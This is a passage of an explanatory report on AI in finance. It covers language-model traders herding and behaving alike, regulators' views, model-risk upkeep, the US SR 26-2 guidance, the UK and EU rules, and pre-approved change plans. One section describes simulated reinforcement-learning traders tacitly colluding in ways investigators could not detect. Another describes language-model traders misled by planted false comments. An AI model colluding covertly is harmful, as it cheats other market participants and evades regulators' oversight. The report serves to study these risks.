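In the uncertain version, the asset's value might not have changed. Traders with a signal know that it has, but the market-maker who sets the price doesn't, so the price responds too slowly to past trades and copying the majority of earlier traders can be profitable. For example, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. A trader with a bad signal should have estimated the value at 83 and bought, but Claude 3.7 ignored the earlier trades, estimated 30 and chose to sell.

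The models' independence was therefore partly a mistake that instructions could correct. When the researchers added guidance on maximising profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A trading firm would have good reason to give such guidance. This herding is rational for each trader and can help prices reflect information faster, but Hansen and Lee note that it can also increase volatility.

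The experiment also gave each trader a separate signal. Real traders often read the same news, and they can all sell at once without copying anybody. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this kind of similarity by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's response that the gap between price and true value explained, and measured how closely the remainders matched. If each remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models is ρ, the variance of the average across N models is

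(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. Averaging ten models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, whereas ten independent models would reduce it to 0.002. Even an unlimited number of similar models would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones.

More capable models were more alike, and sharing a supplier made no significant difference to how alike they were. If that holds generally, firms can't get independent judgements just by buying from different suppliers. But the finding is based on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models. Because the pairs overlap, the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the finding.

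Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one share, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The models could see an accurate estimate of the share's value. The price stayed closer to that value as language models replaced more of the random traders. In a second test, every model read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

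The second test was extreme because the false comments were unanimous and reached every trader in every round. It still shows that similarity among traders can steady or disrupt a market, depending on whether the shared information is right. Each market also contained only one type of language model, so the test can't show how much a mixture would have helped.

### Learning to collude

Traders herd when they copy each other, and they collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. Computer programs may learn to collude without any agreement.

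Imagine two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Each share they buy raises the price by four cents, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Final price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 each | $107.20 | $252 | $252 |
| 60 each | $104.80 | $312 | $312 |
| 90 and 60 | $106.00 | $360 | $240 |

Both do better if each buys 60, but either one could gain by switching to 90. Everyone else is worse off when they hold back, because sellers get less and the price stays further from the share's true value.

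Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of such research, the programs learned to react too weakly to their information and earned more than competition would allow. One of the two mechanisms behind this was the threat of retaliation by rivals, which kept every program from trading too aggressively. This mechanism arose only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large.

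The other kind of collusion came from learning biases the programs shared, and it persisted even in efficient markets. For example, two programs might each lose money on a few large trades through bad luck, stop making large trades, and never learn that such trades are usually profitable. Neither program has to monitor the other, so an investigator looking for threats or messages would find none. These results come from simulations and don't show that programs are colluding in real markets.

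### What financial authorities expect

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board named market correlations and reliance on outside suppliers among the main vulnerabilities from AI. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an "early stage" of monitoring AI and had significant gaps in their knowledge (The Star, *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up*, 2025). The report also examined firms' dependence on a small number of suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). In August 2026 the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks from frontier AI models and from growing leverage in financial markets (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

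In the Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, its Financial Policy Committee accepted that AI could make markets more efficient, but warned that firms might take increasingly similar positions and amplify a shock by reacting alike. A year later, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations that would focus on herding in a sell-off, and that it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. By July 2026 the Bank was most worried about cyber attacks and operational weaknesses, and said AI progress was bringing "a significant increase" in these risks, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

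In a June speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund worried that automated trading would spread from shares and currencies to less liquid markets, where automatic trading halts may work less well. Adrian also said that agents trading with one another might collude in ways that are hard to detect. In July, Adrian (2026) suggested in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many systems reacting to the same information.

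Much of this is still a forecast. Many lenders did receive wrong scores from Equifax, and quantitative funds did lose heavily in the same week of 2007, though the cause of those losses is inferred. In experiments, language models have behaved alike and trading algorithms that learn have colluded. A market crash caused by language-model agents is still only a fear, but *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls it plausible given how such agents work. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey published in November, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to agents in live trading, and none that had recorded coordination between firms in a live market. The lack of observed cases is therefore weak evidence that herding and coordination are not happening.

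### Would more varied models steady markets?

Variety among models can help because independent errors can cancel out. If some models sell too readily and others buy too readily, their mistakes may not move the price much. Adrian argues that well-governed AI could make decisions more diverse and reduce human biases. Adrian also advises authorities not to favour a short list of approved suppliers, since that would push firms towards the same weaknesses.

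Experiments give this case only partial support. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models usually kept prices near the asset's true value, both in markets with one type of model and in mixed ones. But Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that mixed markets could be unstable. They tested 15 models in markets of six forecasters over 50 rounds. The asset was worth 60, but its price depended on what the forecasters expected:

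price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if all six forecast 60, and about 193 if all six forecast 200. Some models kept the price near 60 when trading only with copies of themselves, while others produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds. In mixed markets, bubbles sometimes formed even when bubble-forming models were a minority of the forecasters. The most advanced models detected that others were following the trend and began to follow it too, which could raise their own profits and make prices more volatile.

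The payment rule helps explain this. Forecasters earned nothing in a round if they missed the price by more than seven, so one that kept predicting 60 during a bubble would have gone unpaid. A real investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it and wait. The findings therefore apply more to traders judged on short-term results than to patient investors.

Variety helps most when it removes the specific thing that firms share. A second cloud supplier protects a bank from an outage at the first, even if both run similar models, but it doesn't help a fund whose rivals hold the same shares. That fund should test what would happen if all the funds holding those shares sold at once. If five funds of equal size hold the same positions, and one could sell out in two days by itself, all five together might need ten. Each fund can then limit its borrowing so that it could survive those ten days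 without being forced to sell.

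## Keeping models sound over years: staff, records and supervision

Every safeguard described so far, from the daily check on a model's parameters to the limit on a fund's borrowing, works only while somebody maintains it. Maintenance can take more work than building the model. If two developers build a credit model in six months, they spend one person-year on it. If checking its data, reviewing its results, recalibrating it and answering auditors then take half of one person's time, maintenance adds up to one person-year after two years and four after eight.

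### Why upkeep grows

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that save work now but create more work later. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, then at Google, applied the idea to machine-learning models in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They observed that the learning code was a small part of the systems they ran, and that far more code collected, checked and moved data.

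Their best-known point, about entanglement, is that "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a credit bureau revises its method and everyone's score falls by 20 points. In the earlier lending formula, this multiplies every applicant's odds of default by 1.22. An applicant with a 12.5% chance of default moves to 14.9%, past the 14.3% cut-off, without having missed a payment. The lender could drop the bureau's score and refit the model on the other inputs. But people with low scores also tend to have high debts, so the weight on the debt ratio would probably rise to make up for the missing score. Applicants with high debts and good scores would then look riskier than before.

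Other systems also come to depend on a model's output, often without its developers knowing. For example, a collections department might start phoning every new borrower whose predicted default probability is above 12%. The lender later adds 0.50 to the model's constant to correct for a higher default rate. The new probabilities are right, but the calling list now includes everyone the old version would have scored above 7.6%, and the collections staff can't keep up.

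Old code is another burden. The Google engineers cited Knight Capital, which still had a trading function on its servers nine years after the firm stopped using it.

Over time, the people who understand a model leave. If a model has two developers, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the other, there is a 31% chance that both will have left within five years. Their successors may not know why the training data omit a certain month or which input caused trouble before.

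Software can't reliably recover that knowledge from the model. Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Researchers at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's bank supervisor, found that these tools can rank inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated, as they usually are in real data. *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of PRA slides, warns that the tools are therefore likely to mislead users about how a model behaves.

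The Google paper drew on experience at one company and did not measure the cost of upkeep. More recent evidence comes from banks. In October 2025, the PRA (2025) presented findings to 21 firms. It had found firms whose records contradicted their own policies. For example, a policy might rate every machine-learning model as at least medium in complexity while the firm's list of models rated some as low. The PRA also judged that firms were monitoring such models too rarely, and that a check every six months may be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. That same month, model-risk managers from 10 banks and building societies described gaps in their inventories, monitoring and validation to the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025). Consultancies sell help with such gaps, and neither source gives the number of models affected, but the supervisor and the banks' own staff described much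 the same problems.

### A working minimum

The first requirement is a single named owner who answers for the model's results and has the authority to stop it. Two Sigma took more than four years to fix a weakness that its own employees had pointed out. A warning is more likely to lead to action if it goes to someone who will be blamed for ignoring it. Before an owner changes jobs, a successor should accept responsibility for the model in writing.

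The firm also needs an inventory of every model it uses, listing each model's inputs and everyone who relies on its output. During the Equifax episode, a bank with a good inventory could have found within minutes every model that used the wrong scores, instead of having staff ask around.

For each model, the firm should record what decision it was built for and where it shouldn't be used. Without that record, a new manager won't know that nobody tested the unsecured-loan model for car loans, and using it may look like an easy way to start offering them.

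Someone independent has to be able to challenge the developers, whose careers and bonuses depend on the model's success. The challenger needs the power to block or limit a release, because managers could otherwise ignore a critical report.

The firm should keep every version of the model, along with the training data, the code, the cut-off and the inputs to each decision. Otherwise it can't rerun old decisions after a fault. Storage is cheap, since a year of inputs takes up only a few hundred megabytes at 4,000 applications a day with 20 numbers each. Privacy law may limit how long the firm can keep the inputs, so it should settle the period with its lawyers before anything goes wrong.

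Models and data from suppliers need their own checks, which are harder because the firm can't see inside the product.

Finally, each model should stop running on a set retirement date unless its owner and an independent reviewer renew it, rather than running until somebody objects, as is usual. Renewal should require fresh test results, so that managers can't extend the date automatically. When a model is retired, the firm must delete the live code and give everyone who uses its scores a replacement. It should keep the records, because loans approved on the model's last day will run for years.

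Here is an inventory entry for an invented credit model:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Personal loans, version 3.2, live since 2 March 2026 |
| Owner | Maria Keller, head of personal lending |
| Decision | Approve or refuse three-year loans of up to $10,000; cut-off 14.3% |
| Not approved for | Secured loans, business loans, collections |
| Method | Gradient boosting with 18 inputs, seven of them under monotonicity rules |
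| Training data | 240,000 approved loans made from January 2020 to June 2022 |
| Label | Default within 18 months; probability multiplied by 1.5 to cover three years |
| Test on later loans | January to June 2024: AUC 0.69, calibration gap 1.1 points |
| Known weaknesses | Outcomes for only 100 normally refused applicants; training period includes pandemic payment relief |
| Suppliers | Credit scores from one bureau; income data from a payroll company; both must give 30 days' notice of changes |
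| Users of the scores | Loan approvals; finance department, for loss reserves |
| Independent review | Priya Nair, 12 February 2026: approved, with a cap of 2,400 loans a day |
| Changes since review | 1 September 2026: constant raised by 0.08 |
| Alarms | Early missed payments 20% above forecast; approvals in any segment double in a week |
| Fallback | Version 2.9; switch rehearsed on 14 October 2026, took 11 minutes |
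| Retirement | 31 March 2028 unless renewed |

A detail like the line about the label is easily lost when a developer leaves. The multiplier of 1.5 assumes that late defaults will follow the pattern of older loans. If borrowers start to default earlier, the model will overstate their risk, and someone who didn't know about the multiplier could spend weeks looking for the cause.

An entry like this goes out of date unless something forces people to correct it. Software can compare it with the live system every night, checking the version number, the constant and the list of programs that request scores. An unfamiliar program on that list may belong to a department, such as collections, that is using the scores for a purpose nobody has tested.

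### Models and data from suppliers

Wraight reported that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as highly material. A bank may never see the code or training data of a model it buys, even though the bank's own money and customers are at risk if the model fails.

The bank can still test the model's output by sending the supplier a file of past applications and comparing the predicted probabilities with what happened. The supplier must not have trained the model on those loans, which it may well have done if the bank has shared its data before. Recent loans from the bank's own records are the safest choice, once their outcomes are known.

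The bank also needs a contract that requires notice of changes, and a plan in case the supplier fails or withdraws the product. American supervisors' 2011 guidance included such contingency plans. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the 2026 guidance does not explicitly require them, and advises banks that depend heavily on outside models to consider that change carefully. The omission is a poor reason to drop the plan, because doing so would save a little money but leave the bank with no fallback during a supplier outage.

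The agencies have since proposed separate guidance on suppliers in general, which they announced in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November they gave the public more time to respond (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### The American guidance of April 2026

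On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

The agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The 2011 definition lacked the word "complex" and also covered methods based on mathematical theories. A gradient-boosted credit model clearly counts under the new definition. It is less clear whether the two-input lending formula in the earlier example does, because the agencies don't say how complex a method must be. Knight's order router would not count, so a bank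 still needs strict controls on software that falls outside the definition.

A bank should watch a model more closely the greater the model's inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk rises with complexity and poor data. Materiality combines exposure, such as the value of the loans the model is used to assess, with the importance of the model's purpose. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor it and notice if it becomes material.

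Validation consists of checking that a model's design makes sense, comparing its predictions with outcomes, and monitoring it in use. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model before validation if it limits the model or watches it more closely. The agencies set no fixed schedule. SR 11-7, by contrast, called for a review of each model at least once a year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

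The agencies also advise banks to assess aggregate risk, meaning the risk from all their models together, including models that share data or assumptions. They give no formula, but shared inputs can make the total error much larger. Suppose a bank has ten models for loan losses, each typically wrong by $1 million. If the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by about $3.2 million. If all ten errors come from the same unemployment forecast and are in the same direction, the total is typically wrong by $10 million. A bank can't make this calculation without an inventory that lists each model's inputs.

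The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had set no such threshold before, while the FDIC had used $1 billion since 2017. SR 26-2 is explicitly non-binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but other machine-learning models remain in scope.

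The agencies withdrew several older documents at the same time. One was a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models without replacing it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

### Was the change wise?

Banks had reason to object to the old system. Examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, complained that agencies interpreted it inconsistently (CBA (2025)). The OCC also had to tell small banks that the guidance did not require them to validate every model annually.

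Fixed reviews can waste a lot of work. Suppose a bank has 400 models and spends 15 days a year reviewing each, or 6,000 days in total. If 300 of them are immaterial and need only one day each, the bank frees 4,200 days that it could spend on the models used to decide who gets a loan. This is the best argument for the new approach, but it holds only if the bank spends some of the freed time on those models and classifies its models honestly.

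The case for the $30 billion threshold is weaker because it applies to each bank separately. One small bank's faulty model can't do much damage to the financial system, but small banks often buy their models. If 20 banks with $5 billion each ($100 billion in total) use the same supplier's credit model, a fault in it could do as much harm as a fault at one large bank.

The agencies also now put less emphasis on validators' independence, and consider the rigour of a review more important than where the reviewer sits in the organisation. They are right that a separate department can still approve everything it sees. But an examiner can check in an hour whether a validator reports to the developer's boss, while judging the rigour of a review takes much longer. The 2011 guidance also suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The Two Sigma case shows the risk of letting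 people change a model that their own pay depends on.

Making the guidance non-binding matters most at badly run banks, since well-run ones would probably follow most of it anyway. Examiners can still act against an unsafe practice, but they have to show that it is unsafe. With three-year loans, the clearest evidence may come only after the bank has made thousands of bad loans. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing growing risks from AI, has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The request concerns supervision in general, not only SR 26-2.

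The exclusion of generative AI and agents caused the sharpest disagreement. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that nobody can fully validate a tool in advance if suppliers keep changing it and staff keep finding new uses for it. It adds that avoiding models also carries risks, since a bank that can't use AI against hackers until it completes a validation designed for loan-loss models may be less safe.

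American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, accepts that the old framework was a poor fit for language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

The second argument is stronger. A bank can't predict every failure of an agent, but the simulated bank tests described earlier exposed unapproved payments before any real customer was involved. An owner, a list of permitted actions and a record of versions would be useful for any agent, however fast the technology changes. The agencies could have recommended these without prescribing a method of validation. They did tell banks to apply their general risk management to excluded tools, which leaves each bank to work out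 the details.

### What the agencies did next

In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including AI agents. The request was still being planned in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By then, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

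State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own guide in September. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), it includes questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Many of those banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, so the guide may fill part of the gap.

The largest step came on 4 November, when the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the term that the US government adopted for artificial intelligence in an executive order that autumn. The OCC (2026) aims the framework mainly at generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

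The framework's central idea is to classify a system by the harm it could do rather than by how advanced it is. This is better than a definition based on complexity, because a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework's 16 components include permitted uses, human control, suppliers and recovery from failures. A bank may also consider how it would handle outside agents that use its services, which is relevant to the customers' agents that banks found in accounts this autumn.

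Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks, but many banks will probably prepare answers to the questions they expect from examiners. That could produce better records or recreate the old problem of examiners treating advice as law. The Agent Reliability Profile, published as a draft in September, is one possible format for those answers.

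### British and European rules

Britain's equivalent is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. The European Union instead regulates credit scoring through its AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries.

| | US guidance (SR 26-2) | UK principles (SS1/23) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Banks with approval to calculate capital requirements using their own models | Suppliers and users of AI that scores people's credit |
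| Legal force | Non-binding | Supervisory expectation | Law, with fines |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | Not excluded | Covered if they score people's credit |
| Start date | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 | Originally 2 August 2026 for credit scoring; the EU has moved to postpone this to 2 December 2027 |

The five British principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the harm from models that perform badly. Independent validation has its own principle, whereas the Americans now give it less weight. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, the PRA also brought these banks' stress-test models under the principles in April 2026.

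The British approach doesn't depend on the type of technology, so the PRA did not need to decide whether an agent belongs in a separate category. In a letter to the Chancellor, Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England wrote that they intended to build on the principles in 2026. Firms told the Bank of England (2026) that they liked the approach because it left them room to innovate. Regulated firms are likely to prefer flexible rules, so their support isn't evidence that the rules prevent failures. The principles don't cover banks that don't use their own models to calculate capital, even if a machine-learning model makes all their lending decisions.

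The AI Act has the widest reach of the three for credit. It applies to lenders whether or not they are banks, and classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. Many lenders that use such a system must also assess its effect on people's rights. Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

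Two details of the Act could make models less reliable. It requires a system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, but a mistake on a three-year loan can take three years to appear. Other laws often require banks to keep records longer, and any lender that wants to rerun old decisions should keep its logs longer anyway. The Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives lenders a reason to leave ageing models unchanged when they ought to replace them.

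Borrowers have some protection sooner under a separate EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment and for a person to review it.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem with updates. A company needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that spots strokes on brain scans, and a significant change to the software would normally require a new application. That discourages the company from retraining a model that has started to deteriorate.

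In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve certain future changes along with the device itself. The maker submits what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. In guidance it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommended that each plan have three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the software on scans from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for making them, including the data, the tests, the results needed to pass and the way users will learn of the update.
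3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The plan lets the maker release a change without a new application only if the change follows the plan and passes its tests. The device must also keep its intended use, so the maker can't use a plan for stroke software to turn it into software for finding tumours.

A lender could use the same method internally. Validators might approve a plan that lets developers adjust the credit model's constant once they have 1,000 newly finished loans, provided the change reduces the calibration gap on separate loans. New inputs or new types of loan would need a full review. Approving the plan in advance would make routine repairs faster and stop developers from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results.

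The plan would need to limit the total change as well as each step. If developers can add 0.1 to the constant every month, they can add 1.2 in a year, which more than triples every applicant's predicted odds of default. The PRA recommends tracking small changes because they can add up in this way. A limit of 0.3 from the last fully reviewed version would let a predicted risk of 10% rise to 13% at most before validators had to review the model again.

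Some of the medical approach wouldn't carry over. The FDA reviews a plan before the maker can rely on it, but no American agency approves ordinary credit models in advance. A bank would be giving itself permission, so the plan would be only as good as its validators. (Supervisors do approve the models that some banks use to calculate capital, and might be able to approve changes to those in the same way.)

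Feedback is also slower in lending. Doctors can often confirm a stroke within days, whereas a lender testing an update has to rely on loans it made years ago. Banks find out sooner whether a fraud model was right, and fraud models need updating more often, so they are probably the best place to start. But unlike strokes, fraud changes as fraudsters try to avoid detection, so an update that passes every test on last month's payments may still miss this month's fraud. A fraud plan should therefore include an expiry date and a limited release for each new version.

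The AI Act has a similar provision. Substantial modifications to a high-risk system require a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning after release, changes that its developer specified and assessed beforehand don't count as substantial. For credit scoring, the developer carries out the assessment itself, so European lenders would get the legal benefit of planning changes in advance without the outside review that makers of medical devices face.
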